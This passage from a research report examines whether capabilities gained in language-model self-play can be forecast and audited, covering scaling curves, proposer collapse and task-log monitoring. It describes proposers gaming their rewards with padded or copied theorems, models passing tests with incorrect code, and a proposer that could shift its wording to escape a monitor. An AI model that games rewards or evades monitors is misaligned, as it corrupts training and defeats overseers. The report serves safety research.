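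| Test data | Exponent under self-play | Published exponents for training directly on such data | Error above the floor left after tenfold computing power (self-play) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 | 75% |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 | 72% |
| Speech (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 | 55% |
| Melodies | 0.249 | none found | 56% |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 | 74% |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 | 77% |
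| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 | 37% |

Most of the exponents are close to the published ones or somewhat higher, even though the models had never seen a sentence or a photograph. The main evidence for predictability is that the error on unrelated data fell along a regular curve, although nobody knew in advance which programs the proposer would write.

However, a high exponent means fast improvement, not good performance. In the team's tests with models of one million weights, the error on web text was 5.34 bits per byte, compared with 8 for blind guessing. The exponents also depend on how the data is stored. The exponent for the same test images was 0.066 instead of 0.145 when their colour values were in a different order, and the exponent for speech was 0.141 in 16-bit form.

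DNA is the clear exception. Halving the error above the floor takes about five times the computing power for DNA, compared with about 280 times for web text. This may be partly because the DNA file uses only eight of the 256 possible byte values (upper- and lower-case versions of the four bases). Learning this alone cuts a model's error from 8 bits to 3, before it has learned anything about genetics. Even so, a forecaster who had seen only the other curves would have badly underestimated progress on DNA. The experiment gives much stronger support for extrapolating within a domain than from one domain to another.

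The team trained another learner on programs drawn at random from the same language, with short programs more likely, and its error fell substantially more slowly than the self-play learner's. Among 164 million random programs, none printed a Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The self-play proposer had written programs for all four by round 512, whereas random sampling would on average need more than 53,000 rounds to find any one of them. A developer who measured progress on random programs and applied the same curve to self-play would therefore have underestimated its progress, so a usable curve has to come from the same kind of curriculum as the run it is meant to predict.

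Training on hand-designed artificial grammars, which imitate the nested structure of sentences, beat self-play on text and code but clearly lost to it on images, music and speech. People who choose grammars have a fair idea of where the training will help. The benefits of self-play spread more widely, to kinds of data that nobody had targeted.

Levine's team explains the smooth curves by separating two kinds of information that a model learns from natural data: universal structure, such as repetition and recursion, which appears in many kinds of data, and contingent information, or facts about a particular world. Self-play can generate more of the universal structure but none of the facts. If the supply of structure grows as a power of training time, the error also follows a power law, but it levels off at a higher value than it would with natural data. The team assumes this growth rate and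 doesn't derive it, so the explanation shows that the curve is reasonable but doesn't show that it must continue.

The floor also limits what a model can learn if it starts from random weights. No amount of this training could teach such a model the capital of France, for example. But the Absolute Zero Reasoner starts from a language model already trained on much of the web, so it has plenty of facts to combine with whatever structure it learns.

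### From a fitted curve to a forecast

Levine's team fitted its curves after the runs had finished. It trained models of several sizes, saved them at many points, combined models into ensembles (groups whose predictions it averaged), and kept a configuration only if no other with the same or less computing power had a lower error. This is a standard way to measure the lowest error achievable with a given amount of computing power. However, a developer planning a run has to choose the size, length and settings before seeing the results, and may well get a higher error than the curve predicts.

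The team also used natural data to choose the settings, because self-play offered no obvious way to tell a good learning rate from a bad one. They picked the settings that gave the lowest average error on web text and DNA. They acknowledge this as limited leakage, and neither model trained on the natural data. The leakage matters more for forecasting than for the team's question about transfer, because a developer can't tune on an ability nobody has thought to test, and the curves might be less regular without such tuning.

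Averaging over several runs also hides unpredictable differences between them. The team tested a reward that used only the latest training step instead of the longer history, in four runs with one million weights that differed only in their random seeds. Two ended with an error of about 6.5 bits on web text, while the other two ended at 10.6 and 11.1, worse than guessing. The team had searched through several rewards at small scale before choosing the final one, so the published curves describe a method the team picked because it worked.

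These points narrow the central finding but don't overturn it. For one well-tuned method and models of fewer than 25 million weights, more self-play reliably lowered the average error, though the curve doesn't show which skill the model will learn next. A real forecast would require fixing every setting and stating the expected error for a model ten times larger before training it. If the prediction held for data not used in the tuning, the case for predictability would be much stronger.

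### A long run in theorem proving

Most self-play systems for language models stop improving too early to give researchers much of a curve to fit. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) investigated why, running self-play for far longer than earlier groups had. They used 3,323 mathematical problems, from school to undergraduate level, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The set excluded problems that existing provers solved easily and problems that appeared to be false.

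The system has a proposer, a solver and a guide. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that its makers had already trained heavily on Lean. In each round the solver makes eight attempts at every problem. For each problem the solver has never solved, the proposer writes one related but simpler theorem, which the solver also attempts eight times. Lean checks all the proofs. The main run lasted more than 230 rounds.

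The proposer's reward multiplies two numbers. One is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solver's success rate, as in Absolute Zero. It drops to zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the round. The other is the guide's score:

score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The guide rates the theorem's relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also gives a redundancy rating of 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary premises scores 6 out of 8. If the solver proves that theorem in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before a final rescaling within the round. Any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores zero, however relevant it is.

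Bailey and colleagues then counted how many of the 3,323 problems the solver had proved at least once, and fitted this share with an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the number of answers the models have generated, *R*₀ is the share solved at the start, *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches, *C*ₘ is the value of *C* at which the solver has covered half the distance from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* controls the steepness. If *B* is 1, the solver has covered three quarters of the distance at three times *C*ₘ and nine tenths at nine times *C*ₘ, so each further gain takes many more answers than the last.

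The fitted ceiling was 67.1%, 7% higher than the ceiling for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The self-play system passed the lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds and 6.3 million generated answers, the small model had solved more problems than a version with 671 billion weights solves in four attempts at each.

This curve comes closer to a forecast than Levine's does, because the researchers tested it by withholding data. Across 100 fits, each to a random half of the points, the estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. Fitting only the first 70% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. The researchers therefore advise caution about smaller differences between methods, but someone who stopped at that point could have predicted the end of the run rather well. However, the full run used only about 1.4 times as much computing power as the first 70%, and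 scaling laws for ordinary training are useful mainly because they extrapolate much further. The fit also leaves out the first 100,000 answers, when progress was fast and unrepresentative, so the curve would have been little help in forecasting from the first few rounds.

### What went wrong without the guide

The ceiling depended heavily on the quality of the proposer's theorems. In a run without the guide, the proposer received the same reward for difficulty and still had to write a theorem for each unsolved problem. It eventually learned to write long conclusions of many clauses joined by "or". Such a conclusion is true if any one clause is true, so the solver could sometimes prove it, but the extra clauses made success unreliable, and the difficulty reward favored theorems that the solver proved only some of the time. The share of theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose from a normal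 level of under 10% to nearly 100%, and conclusions grew to almost ten times their usual length.

With these theorems, the solver had more to train on than in the guided run, but it solved fewer of the original problems. The fitted ceiling was 65.5% without the guide, 1.6 points lower than with it. That gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fit, but the guided system was also ahead at every stage of training, which is better evidence that the guide helped.

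Other changes to the design hurt performance more. When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide and stopped showing the proposer the unsolved problems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer wrote many hard theorems, but these didn't help with the problems the researchers cared about. With a proposer that never learned, the solver mastered the kind of theorem the proposer wrote and then had little left to practise. When the team used a popular training algorithm that made the solver's answers too uniform, the solver proved a given theorem either every time or never. The proposer then received almost no reward and couldn't learn, and the solver reached the same ceiling as with no proposer.

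For the last 300 problems the solver proved, the researchers tracked how often the proposer's related theorems were suitable for training, meaning neither impossible nor too easy. They divided the rounds before each first proof into ten equal periods and found that, on average, the share of suitable theorems rose as the proof approached. A developer who saw this share rise for one problem might therefore expect the solver to prove that problem soon.

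It isn't yet clear how good a warning this would be, because the record covers only problems that the solver eventually proved. The solver was improving throughout, so related theorems may also have become trainable for problems it never solved. Testing this would require comparing the 300 with problems that were still unsolved when the run ended. If the share rose equally for both groups, it would reflect only the solver's general improvement. If it rose mainly for problems the solver was about to prove, this would be a rare case in which a self-chosen curriculum could be used to predict a specific success. The warning also depends on a design in which every task belongs to a known target, which isn't true of Absolute Zero.

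### How proposers run out of useful tasks

Other self-play systems reach their limits much sooner. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, studied R-Zero, in which a proposer writes mathematics problems and is rewarded most when the solver's answers are evenly split. They found that almost all of the damage happened between the first and second rounds, when the solver's average accuracy on newly written problems jumped from 50% to 86% in a model with 4 billion weights and from 71% to 92% in one with 8 billion. R-Zero discards problems as too easy when the solver's accuracy on them is above 70%, so most of the proposer's problems were by then unusable. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the larger model's problems were in the useful range.

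As a result, the larger model's average on six mathematics tests barely rose, from 38.9% before training to 39.4% after five rounds. The smaller model's average rose from 30.1% to 38.3%, so an early collapse doesn't rule out a worthwhile gain.

R-Zero penalises problems that repeat one another's wording, but the problems still became more alike while measures of repeated wording hardly changed. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a diversity illusion and gives two reasons for it. First, systems compare a problem only with others in the same batch, so the proposer can return to old themes in later rounds. Second, they compare wording, so two differently phrased problems may exercise the same reasoning skill.

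The verifier can fail as well. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that self-play broke down irreversibly, whatever the reward, once the researchers removed the filter that keeps bad tasks out of the training data. If the reward depends on the solver agreeing with itself, corrupted tasks can receive higher rewards than sound ones, because a solver that keeps making the same mistake agrees with itself most on ambiguous questions. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* reports a milder problem in ordinary self-training, where a model learns from its own answers to existing questions. A mathematics model with 7 billion weights improved from 45.3 to 50.6 on a set of tests by the third round, but further rounds helped little or made it worse.

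This is mostly reassuring for someone worried about unforeseen abilities, because a proposer that keeps writing the same few problems is unlikely to teach a model something nobody expected. The same paper also offers a partial answer to what determines the direction of the narrowing. When the researchers asked several models to write questions without examples, each covered a noticeably different range of subjects, which suggests that pre-training shapes what a proposer writes. They didn't test whether two training runs from the same model drift the same way.

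### Whether training can exceed the starting model

Self-play may also have a ceiling that would apply even if the proposer worked perfectly. Most self-play systems use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which answers are checked automatically. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether RLVR teaches a language model anything new. Sceptics argue that it only makes a model more likely to find answers it could already produce occasionally.

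Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The example below uses invented success rates for a test of two problems.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
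| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 61% |

Training tripled the success rate in a single attempt, but the trained model has almost stopped finding the answer to problem B, so the starting model does better with 256 attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) recounts that Yue and colleagues found this pattern in experiments in 2025. With enough attempts, the starting model eventually overtook the one trained by reinforcement learning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the loss in problems that the starting model solves only occasionally.

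*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that this trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. In its mathematical model, a language model has a fixed set of strategies, shared across problems, and training multiplies the weight of each strategy by a factor that depends on its reward. Since the weights must add up to one, favouring a strategy that solves common problems takes weight from the others. If each strategy works for only some of the problems, any update that raises the average single-attempt success rate must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the losses fall on the hardest problems, the starting model solves more problems than the trained one when both get enough attempts. But multiplication can't raise a weight of zero, so the theorem assumes that training never creates a new strategy. The theorem therefore can't show that the sceptics are right about a ceiling,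 though it explains why the ceiling would look as it does if they are.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identify a mechanism behind the ceiling in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The usual algorithms compare the score of each attempt at a problem with the average score for that problem. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the problems where it most needs training. In experiments on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points.

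They then got past the ceiling with help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, trained the model briefly on the teacher's worked solutions, and resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the starting model. This shows that the limit isn't built into the model, but the result doesn't refute the sceptics' claim about reinforcement learning alone, because the new reasoning came from the teacher. Cai and colleagues also cite more optimistic work, which found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve, and that RLVR improves reasoning when researchers grade the steps as well as the final answer.

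A proposer might supply such help from inside the system. Like ordinary reinforcement learning, the learnability reward gives no signal on a task that the solver always fails. But the proposer can write an easier task that leads toward it, as Bailey and colleagues asked theirs to do. Their results give the idea some support. Ordinary reinforcement learning made 4 million attempts at 3,323 problems, or about 1,200 for each, and left 1,346 unsolved. Self-play eventually solved almost 10% of those.

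That figure probably overstates the benefit of self-play. The 1,346 problems are those that a single run of ordinary reinforcement learning missed, and a second run would probably solve a few by luck. The self-play run also generated twice as many answers. The fitted ceilings are a fairer comparison, and they still differ by 7% in favour of self-play.

If the sceptics are right, developers could forecast the results of self-play by giving the starting model 256 attempts at each task they worry about. Any task it never solved would be unlikely to become reliable through self-play. A model with a 1% success rate on a task has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so the method would catch most abilities at that level. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 23%.

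However, the ceiling is less reassuring than it seems, because the dispute over it is about what a model could ever do, while forecasts usually concern what it will do reliably and when. This report defines a capability as completing a kind of task at a stated rate. A model that breaks into a server once in a hundred attempts has nearly the same pass@256 as one that succeeds nine times in ten. Going from the first rate to the second adds no new latent ability, but it may be exactly the change a developer needed to foresee.

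### When a repair moves the ceiling

Many of the plateaus described so far came from a specific flaw, and researchers have since fixed several of these flaws. Dineen and colleagues simply blocked a random quarter of the proposer's vocabulary and changed the blocked words from batch to batch, so the proposer couldn't settle on one template. The 8-billion-weight model averaged 43.8% on the mathematics tests, compared with 39.4% without the blocking. The same treatment made the smaller model slightly worse, though blocking only 15% raised its average by one point.

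*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) repaired a different fault. Tasks such as creative writing have no automatic check, so a judge model scores the answers, and the solver can learn only the distinctions the judge can make. *J-Zero* trained the judge along with the proposer and solver, using pairs of answers whose relative quality could be guessed from how they were produced. For example, the solver's answer should beat the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. The system was still improving when training stopped after ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and another earlier method had peaked at the second.

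A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge kept pace with the full system for the first three rounds and then levelled off. The difference in design didn't show in the scores from those rounds, so a developer who fitted a curve to them would have made nearly the same forecast for both systems, and at least one forecast would have been wrong.

A repair can also create a new flaw. *CompassPlay* applied its own reward to the same 3,323 Lean problems, in an adapted system whose proposer starts from theorems the solver has already proved. The reward is higher for new theorems that would train the solver in a similar direction to the original proof, so the proposer can earn it most easily by copying the original theorem under another name. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty cut this share to under 0.5%.

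The corrected system needed 93 rounds, and 40% less computing time, to solve as many problems as the system with a plain difficulty reward solved in 150 rounds. By round 150, however, the corrected system had solved 2,031 problems and the other 2,010, a gap that means little with only one run of each. In this case, the better reward mostly changed how soon the solver reached a given level and hardly changed how far it got. A developer could therefore forecast the final level fairly safely but not when the model would reach it, which is a problem if safeguards have to be ready in time.

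So a ceiling fitted to one design doesn't limit the next one. But the repairs so far have brought steady gains of a few percentage points on small models, with no sudden leap. Bailey and colleagues expect their frozen guide to become a limit itself on the hardest problems, because what makes a theorem useful changes as the solver improves. They tested only one model size, so nobody knows whether the ceiling rises smoothly with size, as the error does in Levine's experiment.

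Self-chosen curricula therefore reduce predictability less while a system's design stays fixed. The next improvement may come from a researcher noticing and correcting a fault, and a curve fitted to past training can't predict when that will happen. Bailey and colleagues developed the guide's scoring rules by reading the proposer's theorems throughout a long test run and penalizing each new kind of bad theorem as it appeared. They could see from the share of problems solved that progress was slowing, but they had to read the theorems to find out why.

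## The case that watching the tasks can replace forecasting

Reading the proposer's tasks helped Bailey and colleagues find faults in self-play, and it might also help with safety. A developer who can't predict when a skill will appear may still notice the model practising it, and can then stop the run before the model has fully learned it. If that worked reliably, forecasts would matter much less.

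Self-play suits this approach well because the tasks that build a model's skills are written in words or code that people can read, while nobody can read the skills directly from the model's billions of weights. The tasks also tend to come before the skill, because a learnability reward favours tasks that the solver still often fails. As in the urn illustration, watching the early tasks can make a run much easier to predict.

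Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler make a related argument in an early research agenda on AI systems that help train other AI systems. They tentatively rank supervising self-generated training data above supervising changes to training algorithms, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data and models were already better at curating data than at designing algorithms.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) gives an example of how much a series of tasks can reveal. Its system concentrates self-play on a single hard programming problem. One such problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any *K* numbers that include it. The proposer wrote separate tasks about finding the largest number that divides at least *K* entries, counting the entries that each divisor divides, and finding the best divisor for each entry. A programmer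 who read these could probably guess the target. This is an easy case, though, because the system shows the target to the proposer and the researchers knew what to look for.

Watching the tasks can also give little warning. On many problems that the starting model solved between 10% and 70% of the time, the solver improved sharply within 10 to 20 training steps and then levelled off. The system adds 16 new tasks per step, so the improvement took roughly 160 to 320 tasks. Someone who read the tasks when the run ended, at step 50, would have been too late to intervene, so auditors who want to replace forecasting have to read the tasks as quickly as the system adds them.

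### An audit, step by step

Researchers have tested many parts of such an audit separately. The audit begins with a log that records each task's text, the verifier that checks the answers, the round, the solver's success rate and the training weight, meaning how strongly the task changes the solver. Yoshiyama and colleagues' system already stores every accepted task with the solver's latest success rate, and it counts rejected tasks by reason, such as a program that runs too long. However, it overwrites the old success rate whenever the solver retries a task. An auditor would want to keep the old rates, because a rising rate is the sign that a skill is developing. The log should also include the text of rejected tasks, because the penalties for them influence what the proposer writes next.

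Training weight matters because the number of tasks is a poor guide to practice. In the same system, each step uses 16 new tasks and 32 old ones, so two thirds of the practice comes from tasks that an auditor of new tasks would have read earlier or missed. And under the usual training algorithms, a task that the solver always or never solves teaches it nothing. A rough measure of the weight each time the solver practises a task is

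*w* = *s*(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the success rate. Suppose a stream contains 900 sorting puzzles that the solver gets right eight times in eight, and 100 puzzles about memory errors that it gets right four times in eight. The memory puzzles make up 10% of the tasks but all of the training weight.

The next step is to label each task separately by skill and by hazard, because someone who solves a puzzle about memory errors may learn to repair a server or to break into it. There should also be a class for tasks that fit no existing label, since a proposer may invent a kind of task that nobody listed. Yoshiyama and colleagues measure such novelty by converting each task's solution program into a list of numbers that places similar programs close together, then calculating how much variety each new batch adds. Variety kept growing during training, while the resemblance between the tasks' wording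 and the target problem peaked early and then fell. From these figures, a developer could tell that the curriculum was moving away from its starting point, but not where it was going. The researchers used them only for analysis and never to stop or redirect a run.

The auditor then tracks each class's share of the training weight over time, comparing it with both the previous round and the first. Pope and colleagues warn that small tendencies can grow over repeated rounds of self-training. A class that gains 2% of its own size each round would look stable from one round to the next but would be about seven times as large after 100 rounds.

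Finally, the developer decides before the run which thresholds will pause it. For example, training might stop when a hazardous class of tasks reaches 0.1% of the training weight, or when the solver's success rate on that class passes 20%. The developer can then test the latest checkpoint thoroughly before continuing. Each pause leaves expensive processors idle, so the developer will be under pressure to set the thresholds high or raise them during the run.

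A developer can also act on single tasks without stopping training. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment on models that cheat at coding tasks, in which suspicious samples were either penalised or left out of the training update. With a proposer, a penalty would push it towards writing similar tasks in words the monitor doesn't recognise, while leaving the task out would not push it in either direction.

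### How many tasks someone would have to read

The simplest way to audit a task stream is to read a random sample. If a class makes up a share *p* of the stream, the chance that a sample of *n* tasks contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 95% gives

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The costs below assume that a reader needs five minutes per task and earns $60 an hour, which comes to $5 per task.

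| Share of the stream | Tasks to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $15 million |

Sampling works well only for common classes of task. Bailey and colleagues' proposer wrote one theorem for every unsolved problem in each of more than 230 rounds, and about 1,100 problems stayed unsolved throughout, so it must have written around 250,000 theorems or more. An auditor looking for a class that makes up one in 100,000 tasks would have had to read essentially all of them. The table assumes that the reader recognises every hazardous task, and a reader who misses half of them needs a sample twice as large.

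An auditor who finds one task of a given class can't tell from it whether such tasks are becoming more common. Estimating the class's share of all tasks to within about 20% of its true value takes around 100 examples. If the share is one in 100,000, the auditor would have to read about 10 million tasks to find that many.

Such a rare class may be too small to teach the solver much, since one task in 100,000 amounts to only 100 tasks in a stream of 10 million. But Yoshiyama and colleagues' solver made most of its progress on one problem with a few hundred new tasks, along with repeated practice on old ones. The new tasks came close together and all concerned that problem, so they probably taught the solver more than the same number scattered over a long run would. An auditor should therefore check for short bursts of a class as well as its average share of the whole run.

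Models can read on this scale, although people can't. According to *Reward Hacking*, a web page that summarises the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that summarise text and then summarise the summaries. That is about the number needed to find a class that occurs once in every 100,000 transcripts, provided the summaries keep the relevant detail.

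### Letting a classifier read everything

Sheth and colleagues propose layered oversight, in which cheap monitors screen everything a system produces and pass suspicious cases to more capable, more expensive supervisors. They offer this as a research direction and don't test it. The cost depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose a run produces 10 million tasks, 100 of them hazardous, and a classifier catches 95 of those. A person reviews every flagged task at the same $5 each.

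| False-alarm rate | Hazardous tasks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% | $500,000 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | $50,000 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | $5,500 |

Even the worst of these classifiers compares well with random sampling, which would cost $1.5 million and find about three hazardous tasks. But reviewers using that classifier would look at more than 1,000 harmless tasks for every hazardous one, and people who almost never find anything tend to stop looking carefully.

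A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic for an existing classifier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used one to grade web text and other documents by how harmful they were, and it placed 1.0% of them in the most severe class. Claude Opus 4.6 regraded 975 of the documents in that class, agreeing with the classifier on only 2.7% and judging 61% benign. If every disagreement counts as a false alarm, about 0.97% of all documents were false alarms. Typical mistakes included safety data sheets, spam and source code, and the mistakes on source code are a problem for anyone who wants to screen programming tasks. The check covered only documents that the classifier had flagged, so it doesn't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

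Running the classifier itself took little compute. Scoring the pool of 1.15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) took about 579 hours of work by a single graphics processor. Ten million tasks of 1,000 tokens each would be less than a hundredth of that pool. Scaling down by size underestimates the time a little, because the classifier skipped many duplicate documents in the pool, but scoring the tasks would still take no more than tens of processor-hours.

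*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a layered screen for keeping knowledge related to biological weapons out of ordinary training text. A keyword filter checked every document and sent those with at least two listed terms, fewer than 10% of the total, to a small classifier. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. In models with 6.9 billion weights, filtering greatly reduced knowledge of the subject without measurably reducing other abilities, and later attempts to teach them the subject mostly failed. This is good evidence that screening can prevent a known hazard with a small fraction of the computing power used in training. However, the keywords came from 24,453 documents about that hazard, and nobody could compile such a collection for a hazard that a proposer has only just come across.

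The strictest version of their filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list caught, which was 8% to 10% of the text. A developer could likewise discard every flagged task. Investigating each false alarm takes a lot of human time, but if the system discards flagged tasks automatically, a false-alarm rate of 1% removes only 1% of the curriculum. People would then need to read only a sample of the discarded tasks, to learn what the proposer has been writing.

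An auditor might also track the total number of flags instead of reviewing each one. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a million harmless tasks produce about 1,000 flags, with a standard deviation of about 32. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would sound when a class of hazardous tasks added roughly 95 flags, which would take about 100 such tasks per million. Nobody would have to read a task. But the method assumes that the false-alarm rate stays constant, and in a self-chosen curriculum it may not. If the proposer moved from number puzzles to network software, harmless tasks would probably be flagged more often too.

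### Checking what the tests reward

The text of a task describes what the solver should do, but the verifier determines what the solver is rewarded for, and the two can differ a lot. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect software repairs that would still pass the tests, and it succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 58% of the tasks on average. Rajan also ran 873 solutions from the data used to train an open-source coding agent, all of which had passed their tests but differed from the known correct repair. A model reviewing the results judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, including one that had just added an exception for the exact case in the test.

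Anyone reading only the task descriptions would have concluded that all 873 tasks taught the agent to repair software. Rajan's comparison cost $45.88 in model fees, or about five cents per solution, so applying it to 300,000 tasks would cost around $16,000. But it requires a trusted correct answer for each task, and self-written tasks may have only the proposer's answer. Without a trusted answer, an auditor can easily mistake good work for cheating. When Rajan didn't show Sonnet 5.5 the correct repair, 31% of its supposed cheats turned out to be that repair. Asking another model to judge is not a safe substitute. One that assessed whether new tests would block particular cheats was wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that could be settled by running the code.

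Two experiments suggest that an auditor doesn't need to check everything. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small model learned to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The model gave 97.2% correct answers when the reward was corrected after a full audit, and 95.2% when only a quarter of the accepted answers were audited.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), the best auditing strategy was to start with the problems on which the fewest attempts passed. The models initially cheated on about a quarter of their training attempts, and in coding tasks this strategy cut cheating to almost nothing within about ten steps. Auditing problems in random order took about twice as many audits and still left cheating at 36% to 52%. Removing the reward for a detected cheat was not enough, but changing it from 1 to −1 was. Both experiments concern cheating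 rather than dangerous skills, but they show that success rates, which a task log would contain anyway, can help direct a limited audit.

The auditor's models may be weaker than the model in training, particularly if the auditor is outside the company. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) offers some reassurance. Weaker models repeatedly tried to cheat a set of tests and then repaired them, and the repaired tests were also harder for stronger models to cheat. Rajan reports that the repairs reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating on one set of tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

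### Limits on what the proposer may write

A developer can also reduce how much watching is needed by restricting the tasks. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. How well this works depends largely on how the system measures closeness. If each task only has to resemble the one before it, many small steps can lead a long way from the start. Requiring every task to resemble a fixed collection prevents this drift, but it also stops the curriculum from leading the model to much that the developers hadn't anticipated, and developers often use self-play to find such things.

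They also propose complexity budgets, which would limit how much each product can differ from the last so that people can keep up. These budgets may slow learning, although Bailey and colleagues' solver did better with a guide that ruled out very complex conclusions. That guide was meant to improve the quality of the theorems, and nobody has tested complexity budgets as a safeguard in such a system.

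Written rules are the simplest safeguard to apply. Some, such as Absolute Zero's ban on certain Python modules, are easy to enforce because a program can check them. Sheth and colleagues also have broader principles in mind, which a language model would have to interpret, and they accept that no set of rules can cover every unsafe behaviour. They argue more generally that an open-ended system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety together. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how much a given safeguard would reduce speed or novelty.

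Restricting the format of the tasks may reduce the gains from training less than one would expect. *The Frontier Must Grow* achieved its large gain using only tasks that a code interpreter could answer. With the amount of training data held equal, it found no evidence that repeating the cycle of writing tasks and training on them helped in itself. If that holds more widely, a developer could have the model write all its tasks in advance and let people inspect the whole set, with little loss in performance. But a narrow format doesn't guarantee narrow subject matter, because a short Python program can concern sorting, encryption or the spread of a disease.

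Developers can influence the subjects a proposer chooses by giving it examples. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, researchers had models write 1,000 questions under each of several conditions. When they supplied examples from a pool of 175 human-written instructions, the questions moved closer to the subjects in that pool but didn't stay within its range. On a scale that estimates the number of distinct kinds of question, the pool scored 20.0, and the questions from the most varied method scored 29.1.

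*CompassPlay* uses a set of reference problems to control direction more tightly, and the same calculation might serve an audit. If the reference problems were hazardous ones, the calculation would measure how far each new task pushes the solver towards them, whatever the task's wording. *CompassPlay* doesn't try this, and someone would first have to collect the hazardous problems. The experiment would be useful because a task's text may not show every skill or trait that the task teaches.

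### Reading the learner's estimates of its own progress

Some systems already estimate what they are learning, in order to decide what to practise. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model with 248 million weights to play a text game about picking up objects, growing plants and raising animals. A separately trained version of the same model reads the description of a goal and predicts how likely the player is to achieve it. It learns this from the player's recent successes and failures. The estimated learning progress on a goal *g* is then

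progress(*g*) = |*C*_now(*g*) − *C*_earlier(*g*)|

where *C* is the predicted chance of success. If that chance rises from 5% to 25%, progress is 0.2, and the system will tend to choose the goal twice as often as one with progress of 0.1. A fall from 25% to 5% counts equally, as it did for the robot arm in *CURIOUS*.

A developer could use such estimates as an early warning, since they require no extra tests. A more traditional method that Gaven and colleagues used for comparison stopped every 1,000 training episodes to run 2,048 test episodes for each group of goals. The estimates also cover goals that the player has never attempted. For these, the average gap between predicted and actual success was as follows:

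| Kind of goal | Share of all goals | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 16% | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 0.05 |
| Raise a plant-eater | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| Raise a meat-eater | 0.1% | 0.30 |

The remaining 80% of goals were impossible. Averaged over the four kinds, the error was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that kept a separate record for each goal and so had no data on new ones. But the estimates were worst for the rarest and hardest skill, where a safety team would need them most. The error there was 0.30, so if the predicted success rate was 20%, the true rate could easily be 50%. After training, the system also grouped a few achievable meat-eater goals with the impossible ones, a mistake that would give false reassurance if the skill were dangerous.

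Gaven and colleagues designed the estimates for choosing goals, didn't test them as warnings, and advise against applying their results to open-ended learning in the real world. A developer could also get estimates only for dangerous goals they had already thought of. The method could still be useful alongside a task log. The log would show which hazardous tasks the proposer had begun to write, and the estimates would show how quickly the solver was improving at related tasks it hadn't practised.

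### Auditors from outside the company

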